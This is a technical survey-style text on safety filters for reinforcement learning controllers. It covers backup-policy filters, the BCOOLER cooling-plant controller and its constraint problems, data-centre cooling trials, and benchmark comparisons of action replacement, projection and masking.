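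Kochdumper and colleagues identify four reasons why their filter may reject safe actions:

- It encloses the reachable set in a slightly larger one, because nobody can compute the exact set for nonlinear systems in general.
- It uses one error bound for all actions, although the error for a particular action may be smaller.
- It enlarges obstacles by pushing every face outwards, which adds too much at the corners.
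- It considers only plans of a fixed form, such as two constant actions in a row.

Designers can make each of these effects as small as they like with finer calculations, which take longer. With coarser calculations, the filter may fail to find a safe plan when one exists.

### Learning the way back to safety

Both filters described so far optimise the whole escape plan at run time. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) proposed learning how to escape in advance. Its method, PS2-RL, trains two policies. A backup policy returns the system to a small region where engineers have proved that a simple controller is safe. The other policy performs the task, and a filter corrects its actions so that the backup policy can always still return the system to that region.

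During training, the backup policy receives a score of βⁿ if it reaches the small region safely in n steps, where β is slightly below 1, and 0 if it violates a constraint first or never arrives. It therefore learns to return safely and as fast as possible, which lets a filter use it from more states within a fixed planning time.

At run time, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. It then calculates how the agent's action would change each point on the simulated path. Like a control barrier function, it limits how fast any safety margin along the path may shrink. Because the backup policy is fixed, these limits are linear in the current action. The filter therefore only has to solve a quadratic program for that one action, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's solver must find N actions under a nonlinear model.

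The filter does not require a proof that the learned backup policy is good, because it counts a state as safe only if the policy succeeds from that state in simulation. A poor backup policy therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe. This guarantee assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the equations of motion are known and free of random disturbances.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, with 10 training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. In one, a vehicle with three state variables had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of a lane while following a winding path that went 2.5 m to either side. In the other, a quadrotor with 10 state variables had to fly a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. The table gives the typical distance from the desired path and the percentage of episodes without a violation.

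| Method | Vehicle: error (m) | Vehicle: safe (%) | Quadrotor: error (m) | Quadrotor: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100 | 0.59 | 100 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100 | 1.34 | 100 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8 | 1.99 | 100 |
| CBF-RL with its filter on | 1.75 | 100 | 3.71 | 100 |

Model predictive shielding also simulates a recovery policy, but it switches to that policy when the agent's action fails the test. CBF-RL is the method from the previous section. The two versions of PS2-RL give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the backup policy. The learned policy could recover the quadrotor from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the rates were 69.3% and 35.5%, so the learned policy let the agent fly closer to the ceiling before the filter intervened.

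When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe, because the reward favoured a path above the ceiling and only the filter had kept the quadrotor below it. When they added the filter to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger.

The method's running time increases only moderately with the number of constraints. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Training the backup policy took about 40 minutes, and the task policy took 13 to 14 hours.

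The evidence for scaling to larger systems is weaker. Ten state variables is well beyond the six or so at which the general method for computing control-invariant sets becomes impractical, but the two earlier filters had also reached ten. Larger systems may well be feasible, because the computation needed for PS2-RL's path calculations grows with the cube of the number of state variables rather than exponentially. A walking robot would be a much harder test, particularly because the filter needs an accurate model of it.

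### Slow solvers, moving obstacles and gusts

A filter's answer is valid for the state from which it started planning, but the system keeps moving during the calculation. In 0.14 seconds, the F1TENTH car travels at most 7 cm. A car at 30 m/s would travel 4.2 m. A standard solution, described by Kochdumper and colleagues, is to set aside a fixed time for the calculation, predict all the states the system could be in by then, and plan from those. If the solver misses the deadline, the filter continues with the previous plan or switches to an emergency manoeuvre. The delay still makes the filter more cautious, because it has to allow for more possible starting states.

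Moving obstacles make long plans difficult. Suppose another car can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After 0.8 seconds, it could be up to 2.6 m ahead of or behind where it would be at its present speed. After 3 seconds, it could be up to 36 m away from that position, and the whole road may be blocked for a filter that must avoid every possible position. The traffic tests used 0.8-second plans, which are too short for a car to stop from ordinary driving speeds. There were no collisions in 2,000 scenarios, but the proof did not ensure this result because the basic method guarantees safety only until the end of the plan. For a lasting guarantee, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest requiring every plan to end in a safe stop or adding a separate emergency planner.

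Even a stopped car is not necessarily safe, because another driver can hit it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that designers often weaken the specification so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations. The traffic filter similarly considers only movements that the traffic rules allow when it predicts other vehicles, so its guarantee no longer applies if another driver breaks those rules.

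Some disturbances have no firm upper limit. Suppose the strength of gusts follows a normal distribution and the filter allows for gusts of up to three standard deviations. Gusts then exceed the bound in about one step in 370, or once every 37 seconds at ten steps a second. With a bound of five standard deviations, this happens about once every two days, but the filter must always leave much larger margins. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods when engineers cannot bound the errors.

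A gust that exceeds the bound may leave the system in a state from which no valid plan exists, and the stored plan may fail too, although a violation is not inevitable. Designers can let plans break a state constraint at a high penalty, as Cheng and colleagues did with their barrier filter, so that the solver can still return a plan.

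## Filtering candidate actions in two commercial cooling plants

A predictive safety filter needs a model accurate enough to plan with, and few large buildings have one for their cooling systems. Engineers can build one, but the effort is hard to justify for an older building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that instead learned to predict from a building's sensor records. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, tested it on two working plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

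Every five minutes, the controller, BCOOLER, generates up to 100,000 possible actions, discards those predicted to break a rule, and picks one of the rest, usually the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It has no policy that proposes a single action for a filter to correct.

### Limits on settings and limits on readings

The plants cool water, and pumps circulate it through the building to absorb heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Normally a rule-based program decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, which is a target, such as a water temperature, for the machine's own controller to reach. BCOOLER took over these decisions. In one plant it controlled 12 settings, including the water temperature of each of three chillers, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number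 of cooling towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

The team worked with Trane and the facility managers to draw up 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints, which limit future sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F. The program can check this before it sends the command, and the managers required action constraints to hold at all times. A state constraint might require a water temperature to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) for the next 15 minutes. The program can only predict whether this will hold, because it depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

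The managers could tolerate small violations of the constraints on readings. Using a penalty would have required them to quantify how bad a violation was, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get them to do so. Nobody could guarantee that there would be no violations, so the team guaranteed only that BCOOLER satisfies these constraints whenever its predictions are correct.

### One decision, step by step

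BCOOLER first generates candidate actions, each a combination of values for the plant's settings. In the plant with 12 settings, seven were continuous and five were counts, such as the number of pumps. With only four values for each continuous setting and 432 combinations of the counts, there are 4⁷ × 432, or about 7 million, combinations in total. BCOOLER builds them one setting at a time and drops values that break an action constraint before moving on to the next. This typically leaves around 100,000 candidates. If more remain, it keeps a random selection of about that many. Most candidates are close to the current settings, which allows fine adjustments, and a few are further away.

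Next, ten neural networks evaluate every candidate. They have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders. From 50 sensor readings and the candidate's 12 settings, each network predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading will reach in that time. If μ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading and σ is their standard deviation, a candidate passes an upper limit u only if

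μ + σ ≤ u

The margin σ is small where the networks agree, which tends to be where they have seen plenty of similar data.

Finally, BCOOLER chooses among the candidates that passed. In 95% of decisions, it takes the one with the lowest predicted power plus σ, which favours savings that the networks agree on. In the other 5%, it subtracts σ instead and draws a candidate at random, with lower values more likely to be chosen. This tests actions that look promising but uncertain, and the results make the training data more varied.

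Suppose that the water must stay at or below 45°F and that there are three candidates, with σ shown after each prediction:

| Candidate | Power (kW) | Highest water temperature (°F) | Temperature plus σ (°F) | Power plus σ (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 410 |
| B | 385 ± 40 | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 425 |
| C | 370 ± 10 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | 380 |

BCOOLER discards C, although the average prediction for C is within the limit. It then normally chooses A, even though the networks predict, on average, that B will use less power. In an exploratory decision, the values are 390 for A and 345 for B, so it would try B more often.

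One standard deviation is a small margin. If the true temperature followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. The actual risk could be higher or lower, because σ measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the true temperature. Ten networks trained on the same records can all have the same error. Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted power use from thousands probably makes this worse, because it favours actions whose power use the networks underestimate. These may be unfamiliar actions for which the other predictions are also poor. Daily retraining on the latest data should correct some of these errors.

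### Choosing an action instead of correcting one

Projection starts from one proposed action and changes it as little as possible. If a policy had proposed C, projection might have lowered a chiller's setpoint until the predicted temperature just met the limit. A search can find a quite different combination of settings that uses less energy. For example, running the cooling towers harder increases their power use but reduces the power the chillers need. The rule-based controller kept the condenser water temperature constant, whereas BCOOLER learned to vary it and set it lower on average, which was associated with lower total power use.

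The search also doesn't need a measure of distance between actions, which suits a plant with both pump counts and temperatures to set. The predictions can be nonlinear in the action, whereas Dalal and colleagues' safety layer used linear ones. BCOOLER avoids local optima by trying candidates across the whole range, but it finds only the best action in its sample. It has time to try so many because it acts every five minutes, while the humanoid robot's policy acted 50 times a second.

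Unlike a predictive safety filter, BCOOLER does not check that a safe plan continues beyond its 15 minutes, so it can reach a state in which no candidate passes. The plant then returns to the rule-based controller, its fallback policy. It also does so automatically if a violation exceeds a set tolerance, and either the team or Trane could switch BCOOLER off by hand. The rule-based controller has been in ordinary use for years, but there is no proof that it would bring every reading back within its limit.

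### Three months at each site

Each test lasted three months, during a season of changing weather. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated daily so that both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions.

Even when the controllers alternate days, one may get more of the hot afternoons. The team therefore sorted the hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it. Suppose BCOOLER saved 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. If cool hours made up 60% of the test, the overall saving would be 11%, regardless of which controller ran on more of the cool days.

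BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the original paper introduces them. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, because the machines run near full capacity on hot, busy days, which leaves fewer choices. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests, so the savings over a typical plant might be higher. But the tests did not cover a full year, and a hot summer would probably have lowered the average.

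BCOOLER met the constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers sometimes broke a limit because the team had set it too tight. This result is much weaker than the violation-free simulation runs described in earlier sections, but for a building manager the relevant comparison is with the old controller, which also broke constraints. The tests support the claim that BCOOLER saved energy without making the readings noticeably worse, but they don't show that it would be suitable where a single violation is unacceptable.

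### Rules that left no permitted action

At some steps, BCOOLER produced no action because its constraints had eliminated every candidate. The team traced this to conflicts between the constraints. Suppose one constraint requires a flow of at least 1,500 gallons a minute for each running chiller, another limits each pump to 1,400 gallons a minute, and a third forbids running more pumps than chillers. Any two of these are compatible, but no setting satisfies all three while a chiller is running. The 59 action constraints form 32,509 possible groups of three, too many to check by reading the list. Some limits also depended on values that the facility managers chose, so changing a value could create a new conflict.

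Other rules left some actions available but excluded good ones. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The written specification was therefore stricter than the plant's normal practice, and the team worked with Trane to relax it. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether to relax a rule, because the rule-based controller's action might have been the mistake.

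The underlying difficulty was that the managers had never had to write their rules down this precisely. They could easily look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some rules were also complicated. One of them limited a temperature t₁ by

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where the other symbols are sensor readings or values chosen by the manager. The formula describes a sliding limit. Suppose l₁ is 50, h₁ is 44, l₂ is 60, h₂ is 80 and h₃ is 52. As o₁ rises from 60 to 80, the inner part falls in a straight line from 50 to 44. The rule then adds an allowance of 3 degrees but never permits more than 52, so the limit is 52 when o₁ is 60, 50 when it is 70, and 47 when it is 80. An engineer who swapped two of these symbols would get a limit that looked plausible and was wrong.

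A missing rule is harder to notice than a conflict between rules, which stops the controller from producing actions. The old controller may have respected the missing rule for years only because nobody had programmed it to do anything else, but a search through 100,000 combinations can easily find an action that breaks it.

To limit wear, no chiller could switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the controller needed a forecast of whether the remaining chillers could meet the cooling demand for two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run, based on expert advice and past data, and used the search to choose the other settings.

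### Predictions that ignored the action

The first training data came from less than a year of operation under the rule-based controller. That controller always responded to the same situation in the same way, and many of its settings never changed. A network could therefore predict the next readings accurately from the current ones without using the action, and the early networks often did.

A network that predicts the same water temperature and the same energy use for all 100,000 candidate actions is useless for filtering, even if its average error is low. The filter either passes them all or rejects them all, and if they pass, the final choice is arbitrary.

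To detect the problem, Luo and colleagues changed one setting, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predictions followed a few dozen relationships that cooling experts had described and the data confirmed. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the cooling load is 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), but less when it is 800 tons. The early networks predicted no difference. The average score on these tests became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

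The team then gave each group of predictions its own part of the network, with only the relevant inputs, and used just 50 of the 176 sensor readings. This sometimes increased the average prediction error, but the predictions changed more realistically with the settings. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. To fix this, the team trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. Dalal and colleagues had likewise found varied data more useful than a low prediction error.

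### Drifting sensors and a one-minute limit

A cooling plant changes while a controller is learning about it. Mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion make chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores their efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Each jump makes some of the earlier data misleading.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of these errors. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. With the chiller setpoint at 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F and saved energy. This satisfied the constraint, which applied to the sensor reading rather than the actual water temperature. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2°F too warm and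 the filter could not detect this.

The team also found sensors that were stuck at one value, reported physically impossible values, or used different units from the constraints. A limit of 45, for example, means a different temperature if the sensor reports degrees Celsius rather than Fahrenheit. Automatic checks caught many of these faults and could fill short gaps with earlier readings, but people discovered others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had switched back to the old controller.

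BCOOLER also had to make each decision within one minute of receiving fresh readings, and every additional setting multiplies the number of candidates. The action constraints sometimes left BCOOLER with no options, but dropping forbidden values early kept the search small enough to finish in time. Nobody knows how much each of the team's fixes contributed, because a fair comparison of two versions would have taken longer than the tests allowed.

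### Later trials in data centres and buildings

Some later controllers have no comparable filter. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested one in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on past records, in this case 15 to 20 months of them. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units. The air reaching the servers had to stay below 25°C, and the team built this limit into the reward as a penalty. The system smoothed each action by averaging it with the previous four, then sent the result directly to the cooling units.

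In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14–21% lower than under conventional control. This shows that a penalty can be enough in practice, perhaps because offline training keeps the policy close to actions that operators had already used safely. However, temperatures stayed well below the limit, so the trial provides little evidence of how the policy behaves near it. On a small test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, the policy again caused no violations, but two other learned controllers did. Without a filter, operators have to test a policy to find out whether it will keep temperatures within the limit.

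Meta also relied on training, which it did in a physics-based simulator to avoid the risks of learning on a live system. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the resulting policy, which has set the airflow in a pilot region since 2021. On average, the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within specification. In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other data centres.

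*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, describes the closest successor to BCOOLER's approach. Each of several trained policies generates one candidate action, and a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with sensor data, predicts its result. The system projects unsafe candidates onto the safe region and then selects the best candidate, which a human expert can check before it takes effect. The search covers a handful of actions instead of BCOOLER's 100,000, but each one comes from a policy trained for the task, and the simulation includes physical laws that BCOOLER's networks had to learn from data. The team reports energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control, with no breach of the data centre's service agreements.

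These percentages are not directly comparable because they cover different equipment and were measured differently. BCOOLER's figures cover a whole chiller plant, Meta's cover supply fans, and those from China cover the cooling units in the server rooms. The savings of 20–21% with all units under learned control come from comparing a few days in autumn with two days of conventional control in May. The servers' power use was similar in both periods, but other conditions may have differed. A before-and-after comparison in autumn also showed a clear drop.

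Such problems are common. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the rest, the average cost saving in commercial buildings was 13%. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* states a further problem in its title. In the Chinese data centre, though, when learned control was extended from four units to all of them, savings rose from 14–18% to 20–21%.

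*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. Learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and simulations with simplified assumptions about occupancy or load overstate the controllers' performance.

Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report or discuss the costs of installing and running such a controller. For BCOOLER, the work included long discussions with facility managers, checking dozens of relationships by hand and repeatedly repairing the constraints. A checklist of data faults from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare. But Luo and colleagues concluded that no existing algorithm would have worked without major changes, and they think the method can be widely used only if each building needs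 less engineering.

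## Replacement, projection and masking compared on one quadrotor

The controllers in the earlier sections differ in their tasks, models and safe sets as well as in how they handle a forbidden action, so their results don't show which way of intervening works best. In a benchmark that accompanies their review, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks with the same safe set.

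### A drone, a pendulum and five learners

In the main task, a simulated quadrotor has to hover at a fixed point. It moves only in a vertical plane, so its state consists of its horizontal position, height, tilt and their three rates of change. The agent sets the thrust, which can accelerate a level quadrotor up or down at up to 1.5 m/s², and commands a tilt of up to 15° either way. At every step, a random disturbance adds up to 0.1 m/s² of acceleration in each direction. The reported rewards lie between −1 and 0 and are highest when the quadrotor stays at its target. The second task, balancing a pendulum upright, has one action and no disturbance.

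Krasowski and colleagues tested five standard learning algorithms on both tasks. TD3 and SAC select actions from a continuous range, DQN selects from a finite list, and PPO was tested in a continuous and a discrete version. They trained every combination of algorithm and method with ten random seeds.

### One check, three corrections

The safe set is a control-invariant set, computed in advance, that allows for every disturbance within the bounds. It has flat faces, so a list of linear inequalities Cs ≤ q describes it, with one row for each face. To check an action, the filter encloses all the states that could follow it in a zonotope, a shape made of a centre c plus a fixed set of vectors G, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. The action passes if

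Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where 1 is a column of ones. The first term locates the centre relative to each face, and the second adds up how far the vectors can reach towards that face in the worst case.

Suppose the drone is level and climbing at 0.4 m/s, one face limits the climb to 0.5 m/s, and a step lasts 0.1 s. An upward acceleration of a changes the speed to 0.4 + 0.1a, and the disturbance can add another 0.01 m/s. The action passes if 0.41 + 0.1a ≤ 0.5, so a can be at most 0.9 m/s². If no other face restricts a, the permitted range is −1.5 to 0.9 m/s².

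If the agent proposes 1.2, projection executes 0.9. Random replacement, the main form of replacement in the benchmark, picks any value in the permitted range with equal probability. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no masking method for continuous actions, so they devised one. It shrinks the full range of actions to a box of permitted ones, which must have the same centre as the full range. Here the largest such box runs from −0.9 to 0.9, so the mask multiplies every action by 0.6 and turns 1.2 into 0.72. It also turns 0.5, which is already safe, into 0.3, and rules out the strongest downward accelerations, although they are safe too.

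The three methods also change how the agent explores. A learning policy usually draws its actions at random around a preferred value. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, about 16% of them exceed 0.9. Projection moves these to 0.9, so the agent tries the boundary far more often than any single action within the permitted range. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) gives this distortion as one reason to use a learned mapping into the permitted set instead. Random replacement spreads the 16% evenly over the permitted range, which adds exploration beyond the policy's own. Masking keeps the distribution normal but lowers its mean to 0.36 and its standard deviation to 0.18.

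As with the braking car, projection leaves few permitted actions at the next step. Without a disturbance, the drone climbs at 0.49 m/s after projection, and the filter then permits no upward acceleration. The average random replacement is −0.3, after which the drone climbs at 0.37 m/s and can accelerate upward at up to 1.2 m/s². In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection likewise often left the agent with very few permitted actions after a few unsafe proposals in a row. The centred box can be even more restrictive, since at 0.49 m/s it contains only the action zero.

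### Which action to record

An agent learns from records of its steps, each containing the state, action, next state and reward. When a filter changes an action, the designer must decide what to record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. The table shows each option for the proposed action of 1.2, which projection changed to 0.9, assuming a reward of −0.2 and a penalty of 0.1 for needing a correction.

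| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Penalty | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Safe action | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1.2 and 0.9, in separate records | −0.3 and −0.2 |

The next state and the basic reward always come from the action that the drone carried out. The safe-action record is therefore the most accurate, but it can distort PPO's updates, which assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. TD3, SAC and DQN can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. With masking, only the naive record makes sense.

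### Safe with every method, but not equally good

No filtered agent violated the specification. After training without a filter, the continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC policies for the quadrotor had violation rates of 94–96%. The discrete PPO policy had no violations after training and scored −0.11, and no filtered version of it scored higher. However, the unfiltered agents had broken the limits during training.

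The next table gives the average reward of the trained quadrotor policies and, in brackets, the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. "Replacement" here means random replacement.

| Algorithm | Replacement, naive | Projection, naive | Replacement, penalty | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.24 (2%) |
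| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.24 (37%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.21 (24%) |

With naive records, replacement did better than projection for four of the five algorithms and needed less than a quarter as many corrections. The differences for the PPO policies are uncertain because their rewards had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.16. The difference for SAC is small but much clearer, because its standard deviations were only 0.01.

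The advantage is specific to random replacement. When the filter switched to a fallback controller instead, the average reward with naive records was about −0.23, almost the same as with projection. The fallback did better than random actions with continuous PPO (−0.27) but worse with discrete PPO (−0.34), TD3 (−0.26) and SAC (−0.21).

Masking gave the most uneven results. With TD3 it scored −0.16, better than any other method, but with continuous PPO it scored −0.43, worse than both replacement and projection. Across the four algorithms other than SAC, masking and projection both averaged −0.25 and replacement averaged −0.19. The restriction to boxes cannot explain all of this, because masking also scored worse than replacement with DQN (−0.15 against −0.05), where the mask only deletes forbidden actions from a finite list. However, the results for masking with DQN varied widely.

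A constant penalty for each correction raised the average reward of both methods and cut the number of corrections by about a third. Without the penalty, a proposal that the filter has to correct can receive as much reward as a safe one. Most of the gain came from PPO. Under projection, for example, the share of steps in which discrete PPO needed correction fell from 46% to 2%. The penalty made little difference to SAC.

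Recording the safe action greatly worsened PPO's performance. With random replacement, the filter corrected 86% of the continuous policy's actions and 82% of the discrete policy's, and both rewards fell below −0.4. Recording the safe action did not harm TD3. Krasowski and colleagues report that it helped projection during training, but the trained policies scored worse on average with it (−0.27) than with the naive record (−0.24).

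The methods differed much less on the pendulum. Most policies there scored around −0.07 and needed no corrections, and unfiltered policies did equally well. The main exception was continuous PPO with projection and safe-action records, which scored −1.14.

### When the closest action is not the most useful

All three methods get their safety from the same check, so solving an optimisation problem, as projection does, did not make the drone safer, and it usually did not improve its flight either. Small numerical errors could also leave the solver without a solution, so the filter still needed an earlier solution or a fallback controller. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller. They found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous actions.

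However, the task favours replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that in similar pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the safe set is centred on the state the agent is trying to reach. An action that moves the drone away from the boundary therefore also tends to bring it closer to its goal. In the climbing example, a random permitted action usually slows the climb, while projection keeps as much of the mistaken acceleration as it can. By contrast, when a robot has to pass close to an obstacle, its best route runs along the boundary, and a random action would often push it off course.

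The result is also stronger evidence about one objective, making the smallest change to the action, than about optimisation in general. Krasowski and colleagues suggest moving the action a learned distance inside the permitted set instead of only to its edge, and BCOOLER, the cooling controller, optimised predicted energy use.

Other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues review don't settle the ranking. Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that steering directly away from danger works better than projection when the real world is uncertain. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a fallback worked better than random replacement in managing an energy system, whereas random replacement did better on average on the quadrotor. Later work nevertheless draws a general conclusion from the benchmark. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, describes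 replacement as the best-performing method in a recent benchmark without mentioning that the tasks were small. Krasowski and colleagues themselves ask for tests on more complex tasks.

### Masks that fit the permitted actions

Boxes fit poorly when the permitted range of one action depends on the value of another. Suppose a drone has two rotors, each with a setting from 0 to 1, and the settings may differ by at most 0.1 so that the drone doesn't tip over. The permitted pairs form a diagonal band that covers 19% of all combinations. The largest box inside the band is 0.1 by 0.1 and covers 1% of all combinations, so a box mask would discard about 95% of the permitted actions.

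Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for other convex shapes:

- The ray mask moves each action along a straight line towards the centre of the permitted set, so that the edge of the full range lands on the edge of the permitted set. In the climbing example, the centre is −0.3. The proposal of 1.2 lies 1.5 above it, and the mask scales this distance by 1.2/1.8, which gives 0.7. Full downward acceleration remains available.
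- The generator mask describes the permitted set as a zonotope and lets the agent choose the multipliers. For the two rotors, one multiplier could set the joint thrust and another the difference.
- The distributional mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest.

They compared these masks with random replacement and an unfiltered agent, using PPO and ten seeds. In the Seeker task, an agent must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two other tasks involve stabilising quadrotors, one of them in three dimensions. In the fourth, a two-legged robot called Walker2D must walk without exceeding a limit on the combined effort of its six joints. The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within a column.

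| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Replacement did about as well as masking on the two quadrotors but far worse on the other tasks. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues suggest that masking wins when the permitted set is not too small. That set made up 70% of all actions in Seeker, but only 28% and 25% for the quadrotors. Walker2D doesn't fit this explanation, because masking won by a wide margin there even though only about 8% of actions were permitted.

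How the task relates to safety may explain the results better. The quadrotors again had to stabilise inside their safe sets, where a random safe action does little harm. In Seeker, an obstacle lies on the direct route to the goal, and walking needs coordinated joint movements that a random substitute would disrupt. If so, random replacement succeeded in the earlier benchmark partly because the task was hovering.

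On Walker2D, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as training without a filter. Replacement took 2.5 times as long and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, because it sampled each action with a long random walk through the permitted set. The generator mask's weakness was that its zonotope had 36 vectors, so the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints.

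This comparison leaves out projection. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) trained agents with adapted versions of projection and the ray mask on three control tasks. Their simulator calculates directly how a change in the action affects the reward, so the agent need not estimate this by trial and error. The filtered agents matched or outperformed unfiltered ones. Unlike projection, the ray mask changes almost every proposed action but keeps different proposals distinct.

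### Learning from a truncated distribution

The distributional mask had another problem besides its running time. PPO's policy update depends on how likely each executed action was. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues calculated this from the original distribution, although the mask had cut part of it away.

The error can move the policy's mean in the wrong direction. Suppose the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the limit is still 0.9. Only 2.3% of the original distribution lies below the limit, and the executed actions average about 0.79. If an action of 0.85 earns an unusually high reward, the policy should raise its mean slightly to make such actions more common. But a learner that uses the original distribution lowers the mean, because 0.85 is far below 1.5, and this makes actions near 0.85 less common among those executed.

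Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, correct the calculation. They use an exact formula for boxes, and for other convex shapes they approximate the permitted set with boxes inside and around it. They tested PPO and SAC with ten runs each. In two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker, both algorithms failed or struggled to learn with the uncorrected probabilities and did much better with the corrected ones. On the planar quadrotor, PPO did best with boxes and the exact formula, but when the permitted set had a more general shape, the uncorrected version slightly outperformed the approximations. The success with boxes suggests that the box shape was not the only problem with the original mask.

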